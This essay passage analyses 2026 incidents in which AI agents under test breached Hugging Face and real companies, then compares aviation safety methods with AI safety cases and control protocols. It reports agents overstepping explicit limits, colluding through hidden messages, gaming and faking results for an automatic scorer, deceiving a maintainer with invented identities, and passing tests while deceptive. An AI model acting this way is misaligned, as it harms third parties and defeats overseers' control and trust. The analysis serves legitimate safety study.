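OpenAI adds that it is hard to say where cheating begins, because people often want an intelligent agent to find shortcuts. For example, an engineer would be pleased if an agent noticed that somebody had already fixed the same bug elsewhere, though an examiner would call that copying.

How often agents cheat depends heavily on the task. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026) summarises a May 2026 report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and states that at least 16 per cent of successes on hard tasks involved cheating. This figure is second-hand, so it needs some caution. It is also a share of successes, which can rise without any increase in cheating. Suppose an agent cheats successfully on two tasks in every hundred, and honestly solves 90 if the tasks are easy or 10 if they are hard. Cheating then accounts for about 2 per cent of its successes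 on easy tasks and 17 per cent on hard ones.

easy tasks: 2 / 92 = about 2 per cent of successes

hard tasks: 2 / 12 = about 17 per cent of successes

The agent is equally dishonest in both cases, but a user who sees a success on a hard task has much more reason to check how the agent got it.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent was given a program with a known weakness and had to break in using only that weakness. To measure the models' maximum capabilities, OpenAI had switched off, for these tests, some of the safeguards it uses in its public products. It intended to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet.

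About 1,200 agents found a way to leave each other messages, and roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR carried out with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The agents reached parts of Hugging Face's internal systems and copied private data. About 95 per cent of those involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent, and most or all of the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

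Under the agents' instructions, any approach except using the specified weakness would count as a failure. But many of the tasks had no legitimate solution. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent). These 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. On those figures, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the discussion.

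OpenAI says the agents were trying to steal solutions, while METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary that the agents had a universal way to cheat within four hours. But they had read the ExploitGym paper, and they expected the scorer to check their records and reject any improperly obtained answer. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have had a perfect score by submitting what they already had. The two accounts of the motive overlap a good deal. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, METR found that 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or earlier attempts at the tasks.

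OpenAI calls the behaviour misaligned and attributes the breach to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages that drew other agents away from their instructions. METR did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour.

An early report in Fortune (2026) said that the AI didn't know it was hacking and was just completing a task. METR's later evidence contradicts the claim that it didn't know. One agent wrote that "the user only authorizes target server", and another acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, then added "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

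### What Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute found

After OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models gained access to the real systems of three organisations. In each run, the exercise was to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that supplied the exercises.

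In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target, found a real company with the same name, and took passwords and other data from it. In each run, the model eventually recognised in its reasoning that the company was real, but continued.

In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public site, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. To publish it, the model needed an account, which required an email address. It tried and failed to get money for a phone number, which it needed to register the email address. Early on, it had written that publishing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. In the remaining run, an unreleased model broke into a company's application, worked out that the target was real, and stopped.

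Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and says it saw no evidence of "a model pursuing a goal of its own". The company is judging its own products, although it was discussing an outside review with METR. It also notes that only its newest model stopped unprompted, but six runs on different tasks are far too few to show a trend.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar experience when it gave agents two cybersecurity challenges between 25 and 28 July. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber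 testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to press its maintainer to approve it. The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no resulting harm, according to its technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026).

AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately tests models with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, so the internet access was not a misconfiguration this time. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI named five possible contributing factors and acknowledged that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do online. Even so, Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the behaviour was more severe than AISI had anticipated.

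The rates in the two reviews are very different:

Anthropic: 6 of 141,006 runs = about 0.004 per cent

AISI: 10 of 122 runs = about 8 per cent

Anthropic counted only successful break-ins, whereas AISI also counted failed attempts and deliberately gave its agents internet access. Neither figure is a general rate of misbehaviour. Together they suggest that agents' behaviour depends heavily on what they can access in a particular test.

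### Faulty set-ups or harmful choices

People made avoidable mistakes before the incidents, which supports the view that the incidents were ordinary failures of configuration and access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warnings. In May, an agent working on an impossible spreadsheet task tried to get out of its test environment. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents in an ExploitGym run, but the staff on duty advised that stopping the run wasn't necessary. OpenAI fixed some of the weaknesses in early July and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, the day before agents got back onto the internet.

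Ordinary safeguards also seem to make a large difference. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and surrounding software of its public products could make models more than a hundred times less likely to attack systems outside their task. It also found that a second model that reviews risky actions before an agent takes them would have flagged most of the dangerous steps. This is good evidence for the kind of control that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, but it isn't a complete answer when a company runs so many agents. If a hundredfold reduction had applied evenly to the 700 attackers, seven would have remained, and it took only one agent to find the exposed login details that the others then used.

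The set-up explains what the agents could access, but not why they accessed it. A cruise control with an internet connection would still only hold a speed. The agents took steps that made sense only as means to an end, such as looking for money to pay for a phone number, which they would use to get an email address and then an account. Omohundro described this kind of chain of instrumental goals, though this one was short and began with an assigned task.

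The agents also found new routes when OpenAI closed the old ones. In early July OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it had found and erased the messages that agents had left each other. By 8 July, agents had invented a different way to leave messages. Cruise control doesn't adapt like this. If a mechanic reverses the throttle, it goes on applying the same formula. Habit alone can't account for the agents' new method, because the old one no longer worked, but it may explain some of the new behaviour, since OpenAI had trained the research model while the earlier message board existed.

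The agents' choices varied. METR found that over 90 per cent of the 533 agents already using the message board quickly joined the attack. One agent judged it malicious and stayed out. Another proposed to the other agents that it email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but dropped the idea when one of them objected that this would be manipulation. So the models could apply ethical limits to their actions, unlike a malfunctioning tool, but they rarely did.

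Anthropic's incidents fit the first reading best, because its models had false information about where they were and mostly did what the exercise called for. The exception is Opus 4.7, which carried on after recognising that it was attacking a real company. In two of its four runs it justified this by reasoning that the company must be part of the exercise, but in the other two it didn't. The Hugging Face breach fits the second reading best, because the agents knowingly acted against explicit instructions. The AISI case is harder to place, because nobody had told the agents what was off limits, but a person wouldn't normally need to be told not to invent identities to deceive a stranger.

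Both readings can be true of the same incident. Better configuration would have prevented much of the harm, and a company that relies on configuration must expect its agents to search for any gaps it has missed.

### Whether any of this shows a lasting goal

OpenAI wanted the agents to break into a program through one particular weakness, but the agents tried to get a passing score by other means. That is misalignment, since they pursued something other than what the developer intended. It doesn't follow that they had a goal that would outlast the test. Nearly everything they did, including the attack on Hugging Face, was meant to get a score that OpenAI had set up.

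The agents' attitude to their own continued operation is also evidence against a lasting wish to survive. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, so that others could learn how the scorer worked. One that still had a large budget left hesitated, then wrote "Sacrifice rational" and agreed. Bostrom had allowed for this, saying that an agent might not care about a particular copy if another with the same goal carried on. The incident is therefore compatible with his theory, but it is not evidence of a drive for self-preservation.

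The strongest evidence that agents pursue something beyond their assigned task is that they helped each other at their own expense. METR found this motive in 21 of the 100 agents it classified. An agent with little time left also passed its notes to another that had the same task and a larger budget, so the project continued after the first agent had finished. OpenAI had trained its models to work together using an official messaging tool, and it thinks they simply extended this habit to places where nobody wanted it. Such a habit can cause serious trouble even if the agents have no plan for the future.

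Agents also faked outputs in at least 96 of about 1,300 records, mostly in small and obvious tests. In their written reasoning, they aimed to fool the automatic scorer and rarely mentioned hiding anything from people. However, no agent tried to alert a human to what was happening, and METR found only three to six that considered it. In the AISI tests, agents did try to deceive a person, apparently still to complete the challenge.

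The investigators can't rule out a lasting goal either. OpenAI limited METR's inquiry to a few weeks and excluded the question of whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. According to The Decoder, METR has argued for fuller investigations into whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would deal with the cause. Until somebody answers those questions, the records are evidence of what these agents did to finish their tasks, but they provide very little evidence of what a more capable model would want.

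### How much the agents still depend on people

METR's investigation also shows that agents are far from working reliably alone. Its staff had six days at OpenAI to examine more than a thousand extremely long records, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents produced well over a thousand pages, which were hard to follow and often failed to pick out the most important findings. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of records. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of those they were studying, which matters a good deal in an investigation of misconduct.

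METR thinks that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that people could not have done the work in the time available without the agents. Narayanan and Kapoor call this the gap between capability and reliability. The agents could do an enormous amount of research, but somebody still had to decide what was worth knowing and whether it was true. In a situation much like the one Bainbridge described, METR found this so difficult that it had to accept much of the agents' work without fully checking it, and it couldn't rule out that they had misled it.

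The attacking agents had similar weaknesses. They spent days trying to defeat a check that OpenAI wasn't running. One asked for objections to a plan and allowed about 40 seconds for an answer. Others noticed that their environments sometimes restarted, claimed to see a pattern based on very little evidence, and wrongly predicted when the next restart would come. As far as METR could tell, the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer.

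These failures are some comfort to people who fear a flawless strategist, but less to people whose servers agents could attack. Dependence on people limits how useful present agents are much more than it limits the damage they can do. A company can't use an agent unsupervised if nine out of ten of the agent's plans fail, because the company needs most of them to work. An attack may need only one plan to work, and the agents could share whatever succeeded.

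### Two predictions about the limits of AI

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor said they had tried to make predictions that could test whether AI was behaving like a normal technology. Two of these predictions concern abilities that would give an AI system power over people. They expected AI would not clearly outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

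The prediction about persuasion sets two conditions, and a test could meet only one of them. For example, if an AI system raised far more money for charity than professional canvassers did, that result would meet the condition about trained people. Donations are also a better measure of persuasion than asking people whether they have changed their minds.

Even a large lead for AI at raising donations wouldn't clearly meet the prediction's condition about self-interest. A donation costs the donor money, but people often give willingly and are glad afterwards. Persuading someone to give £10 to a hospital is very different from persuading them to hand their savings to a fraudster or their employer's computer password to a stranger. No researcher could ethically test that kind of harmful persuasion in full, so this part of the prediction would remain open.

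AISI's worst case is closer to what they had in mind. The agents used false identities to try to get an open-source maintainer to accept malicious code, which would have been against the maintainer's own interests, but they failed. One failed attempt is weak evidence, especially since nobody measured how often a skilled human fraudster would have succeeded with the same maintainer.

The forecasting prediction needs a different kind of test, in which AI systems and trained forecasters give probabilities for the same events before anyone knows the outcome. A common way to score them is to square the gap between the forecast and what happened, so that lower is better. If one side gives an election result a 70 per cent chance and the other gives it 80 per cent, and it happens, the scores are

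0.3² = 0.09 and 0.2² = 0.04

The second forecaster looks much better, but if the election had gone the other way, the scores would have been 0.49 and 0.64. One election isn't enough to tell skill from luck, so a fair comparison needs many questions. It should also let the human forecasters work in teams and use simple software, since Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with people who have tools. The incidents of July 2026 provide no such comparison, and skill at breaking into computers is weak evidence that a system can predict an election result.

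## Would the methods that made aviation safe work for advanced AI?

Several of the controls that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend for AI come from industries that learned to operate dangerous machines safely, and aviation has one of the best safety records. People trust autopilots because manufacturers, regulators and investigators spent decades finding out how aircraft fail. Whether people can come to trust AI as much depends on whether its failures can be studied in the same way.

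### How flying became safe

In 1959, when commercial jets were still new, they had more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures, according to Boeing figures quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation. By 1969 the rate was below five. The airlines' trade body, IATA (2026), reports an average of one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights for 2021 to 2025, or about 0.18 per million. The two organisations don't count exactly the same flights, but the rate is now roughly 1/200 of what it was in 1959.

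Single years are less informative. The United Nations aviation agency, ICAO, counted 0.27 fatal accidents per million departures in 2024 and 0.11 in 2025, yet deaths rose from 296 to 387 because one crash killed 260 people. The rate for all accidents, including those without deaths, rose from 1.87 per million departures in 2023 to 2.56 in 2024 (ICAO, 2025), then fell to 2.2 in 2025. The death count also depends on which accidents are included. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists 67 deaths on board in 2025 because it leaves out Air India flight 171, whose cause was still undetermined.

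Before passengers fly on a new type of aircraft, its manufacturer must convince a regulator that the systems are safe, and the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes how. The manufacturer states the conditions in which the aircraft will operate, including turbulence, lightning and rain, and shows that the equipment works in all of them. Engineers then work out what would happen if each function failed. A minor failure, which gives the crew slightly more work, may happen during the life of each aircraft. A catastrophic failure would kill several people, and engineers must show that they don't expect one to happen during the combined lives of all aircraft of that type.

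Aviation engineers look for dangerous failures in two ways. *Failure modes and effects analysis* starts with a failed part, such as a stuck valve, and traces the consequences. *Fault tree analysis* starts with the disaster and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Because no single failure is allowed to cause a catastrophe, important systems have backups. Engineers also check whether a fire, a burst tyre or a maintenance error could disable a system and its backup together.

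The certification process can go wrong. The 737 MAX was certified with software that relied on one sensor, because Boeing had misjudged how crews would respond. The 2024 guidance puts more emphasis on documenting pilots' response times, as Congress instructed after the crashes.

The aviation industry keeps learning from mistakes and accidents once an aircraft is in service. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA. Accident investigators such as the NTSB and BEA work separately from the regulator, and under international rules their job is to prevent accidents rather than assign blame.

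### One catastrophic failure in a billion hours

The FAA expects the calculated probability of a catastrophic failure to be about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour, or lower. The figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and that the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them. They later assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic system failures, and divided the allowance for system-caused accidents equally among them.

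severe accidents from all causes: 1 in 10⁶ hours

severe accidents from aircraft systems: 1 in 10⁷ hours

each of 100 catastrophic failures: 1 in 10⁹ hours

The target applies to one kind of failure, not to the aircraft as a whole. According to Boeing, the world's commercial jets flew 78.3 million hours in 2025. If one kind of failure occurred at exactly the permitted rate across that many hours each year, it would cause a disaster about every 13 years.

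Testing alone cannot establish a rate this low. If a system has a constant probability p of failing in any hour, the probability that it runs for n hours without a failure is about e^(−np). To be 95 per cent confident that p is below the target, engineers need a failure-free run so long that a system failing at the target rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of completing it without failing.

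e^(−np) = 0.05, so np is about 3

n = 3 / 10⁻⁹ = 3 billion hours

Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once per billion hours takes about three billion hours of testing without a failure, according to a statistical rule called the rule of three. A thousand systems running day and night would need about 342 years to reach that total. Commercial jets have flown 1.97 billion hours since 1959, which is still too few.

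In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli looked for ways around this problem and found none that worked. One idea is to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In one of their examples, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs before the predicted rate was low enough, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

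Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the computer take a majority vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together in about three runs in a trillion. But programmers tend to find the same things difficult. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Littlewood concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds is "relatively modest".

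Butler and Finelli warned in 1993 that major disasters would almost certainly become more frequent unless people changed how they designed and verified life-critical software. Disasters have not become more frequent in commercial aviation, where the fatal accident rate was 60 per cent lower in the last decade than in the one before. Either the methods improved, or they were always better than testing could prove.

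### What regulators rely on instead

Engineers can sometimes test a simple system exhaustively. The FAA accepts that this may be impossible for a complex system, because nobody can list all its states or because there are too many to test. It then relies on *development assurance*, in which engineers write down what the system must do, check that these requirements are correct and complete, and verify that the design meets them. They do this more rigorously where a failure would do more harm.

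Knowing the design also lets engineers calculate very small probabilities from larger ones they can measure. Suppose an aircraft has a main pump and a backup, and losing both would be catastrophic. Inspections keep the chance that the backup has failed unnoticed to 1 in 1,000, and the main pump fails once in a million hours.

1/1,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/1,000,000,000

Engineers could multiply the two pumps' failure probabilities instead of testing the pair for three billion hours, because they know how the pumps are connected and have checked that one cause won't disable both. But the FAA does not accept a calculated figure on its own if experience suggests that the failure can happen.

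Developers can't do this calculation inside a language model. They can't list parts that each do a known job, or trace any requirement to particular values in the network. Researchers have recovered rough maps and short plans from a small model's internal activity, but a fault tree needs far more than that. So fault trees and development assurance, which support the strongest claims in aviation, depend on knowledge that AI developers don't yet have.

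Other methods require much less understanding of the model. A company can limit an agent's operating conditions, report incidents and let outsiders investigate them without knowing how the model works. It can also draw a fault tree for the ordinary software that controls the agent's permissions, monitors it and raises alarms. The agent would appear in the tree as a single box, and a careful engineer would assume that it sometimes does something harmful.

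Aviation's use of redundancy is harder to transfer to AI than it looks. If a monitor misses one harmful action in a hundred, three independent monitors would all miss only one in a million, but three copies of the same model with the same blind spot would still all miss one in a hundred. Models from different companies may share blind spots too, because they learn from much of the same text. Unlike ice or a burst tyre, an agent trying to evade its monitors could also look for an action that all of them miss.

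### Self-driving cars as an intermediate case

Waymo's cars depend heavily on neural networks trained on examples, and engineers can't analyse these networks as they would an autopilot. But the cars drive only in approved areas and weather, and can often stop when something goes wrong. This makes them a useful test of whether a safety record can justify trusting a learned system.

In 2025, Waymo's researchers published a peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* covering 56.7 million miles that the company's cars had driven without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They compared the cars' crashes with an estimate for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85 per cent fewer with suspected serious injuries or deaths.

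The company was assessing its own product, and the human rate is an estimate because many minor crashes are never reported to the police. Still, these weaknesses are unlikely to fully explain gaps this large. There is much less evidence about deaths. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) applied the same reasoning as the rule of three to the American rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. It found that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that they were no worse than people. The company's study covered about a fifth of that distance.

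A driving record is useful evidence of safety because human drivers crash often enough to provide a comparison, and because next year's streets will be much like this year's. An AI agent with many different tasks can't be assumed to face similar conditions in the future. When the risk is a catastrophe, there are also too few past cases to provide a comparison.

Companies also need a reason to build such a record before expanding. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety helped self-driving companies such as Waymo do better in the market than less safe rivals such as Cruise and Uber. They also give regulators some credit, because the threat of losing a licence restrained the companies.

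The argument is convincing for Cruise, which lost its California permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023. But four companies are a small sample, and Waymo also had an early start and a very rich parent company. Tesla, the fourth, fits the argument less well. The essay describes it as aggressive and facing lawsuits, but it had stayed in business through years of fatal Autopilot crashes.

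### Whether low-stakes work is a good test

Narayanan and Kapoor expect something similar to happen with AI in general, so they doubt that a system that takes instructions too literally would ever be in a position to do great harm. Suppose somebody asks a robot to get paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible. If the robot ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips, its owners will switch it off and redesign it. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this response as a basic feature of how organisations adopt technology.

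This is a good answer to the crude version of the paperclip story, since careless behavior in a system tends to be noticeable. The development of self-driving cars also roughly fits the argument. For more than two decades, safety limited how far each round of road testing could go beyond the last.

One of the essay's own examples is a program for predicting sepsis, made by the health software company Epic, that seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The program took into account whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors often do because they suspect sepsis, so the test data in effect contained the answer. Hospital use exposed the fault, but only after doctors had begun to receive bad predictions about real patients.

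A general system can meet many more conditions that its tests didn't cover. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) points out that millions of users may put more effort into getting round a model's restrictions than its testers did. Some dangerous inputs may also be too rare to appear in a trial. If one request in a million causes a serious failure, a trial of 100,000 requests has about a 90 per cent chance of missing the problem. A service that handles 100 million requests would have about 100 such failures.

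A longer trial would reveal more failures on rare inputs, but it would not expose a system that behaves well because it recognises the trial. Suppose 55 of 100 new systems are sound, 40 are careless and 5 behave well only while the stakes are low. All 55 sound systems pass the low-stakes trial, along with 4 of the careless ones and all 5 deceptive ones.

systems that pass: 55 + 4 + 5 = 64

careless share: from 40 per cent to about 6 per cent

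deceptive share: from 5 per cent to about 8 per cent

The trial is very good at removing careless systems, but a system that passes is slightly more likely to be deceptive than an untested one. The numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true share of deceptive systems, which may be zero. A model can also mistake reality for a simulation. In one of the 2026 incidents, Claude Mythos 5 made this mistake about the internet and published malicious software.

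Narayanan and Kapoor reply that deception is "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. Volkswagen's emissions fraud is a precedent for catching a machine that behaves differently under test. The company sold diesel cars with software that detected an official emissions test and fully controlled pollution only then. The fraud came to light after researchers measured the exhaust on ordinary roads. AI developers could likewise compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in use.

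That comparison would catch a model that misbehaves regularly. The diesel cars polluted on every journey, whereas a model that misbehaves only when a rare opportunity arises might give investigators nothing to measure beforehand. Researchers can also train models to deceive and test whether their detection methods work on them, which Clymer and colleagues consider one of the more promising approaches. The test is useful only to the extent that the artificial deception resembles the real kind, and they think that showing a capable model isn't faking good behaviour will probably require fundamental research advances. Deception may well be an engineering problem, but when it succeeds it hides the failures that engineers usually rely on to improve a design.

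Aviation became safer by learning from many failures. Boeing counts 645 fatal accidents involving commercial jets since 1959, with more than 30,000 deaths on board. The industry survived each one and could investigate it and improve later aircraft. Gradual deployment works for AI only if its early failures are also small enough to recover from. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge an exception, a company so large that its mistake "might take down civilization with it". They consider that much concentration of power a greater problem than the accident itself, and recommend decentralisation and resilience. Those measures would limit the damage from one company's failure but would help less against a fault shared by many companies' systems.

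The argument also assumes that the early stages are harmless, but the breaches of 2026 happened during tests, before anyone had given the agents important work.

### Safety cases, audits and investigations for AI

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. Six British industries already used safety cases when Clymer and colleagues adapted the idea to AI, borrowing from failure modes and effects analysis. In their version, developers describe the whole system and list unacceptable outcomes, such as a model's weights leaving the company's servers. They justify their assumptions about the setting, then estimate the risk from each part of the system alone and from parts acting together. Estimating the risk from parts acting together would have been important for the 1,200 agents that found a way to exchange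 messages.

Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of argument that an AI system is safe. For example, developers might need to show that an agent managing a company's servers won't attack another company. They could argue that it lacks the skill (*inability*), that its restrictions would stop it (*control*), that it reliably behaves well even though it could attack (*trustworthiness*), or that a credible AI adviser judges it safe (*deference*). Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move through these arguments in that order as models became more capable. After the Hugging Face breach, it would be difficult to argue that the leading models lack the skill to break into another company.

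Their example of an acceptable threshold is a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe while the system is in use. That sounds much looser than aviation's one in a billion, but the AI figure covers an entire deployment, while the aviation figure covers one kind of failure in an hour of flight. The greater difference is that aircraft engineers can calculate their figure from measurements of individual parts, whereas AI developers would have to rely much more on judgement.

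*A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak et al., 2025) works through the control argument for a hypothetical agent that might leak an AI company's secrets. A team of testers modifies the agent to leak as much as it can, then checks whether the safeguards stop it. The company must then argue that the testers brought out the agent's full ability, that the safeguards will work at least as well in real use, and that its estimate of the risk is cautious. The company doesn't need to know the agent's aims, because the testers assume the worst, but the result still depends on nobody finding a better attack than the testers did.

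Anthropic went further in October 2025 with a report on the risk that its models would sabotage its work or that of others. Anthropic called the risk very low but not completely negligible. METR reviewed the report and agreed with the overall conclusion but disputed parts of the reasoning. Having an outside reviewer who can disagree in public is a step towards an audit. But the report covered a model that customers had been using for months, whereas an aviation regulator reviews the safety argument before passengers fly.

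A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although its safety case had recently been completed. The official review, by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. Clymer and colleagues suggest that reviewers also consider a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous. They also suggest that auditors keep checking and withdraw approval if new evidence undermines the original argument.

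California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law covers a much narrower range of events than aviation's confidential reporting systems, which also accept pilots' reports of mistakes that harmed nobody.

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach was the closest of these efforts to an air accident inquiry, but OpenAI limited its length and scope. When an airliner crashes in the United States, the manufacturer supplies experts to the NTSB, but the NTSB decides what to investigate and can demand documents. A legislature could give AI investigators those powers before anyone understands how a language model works.
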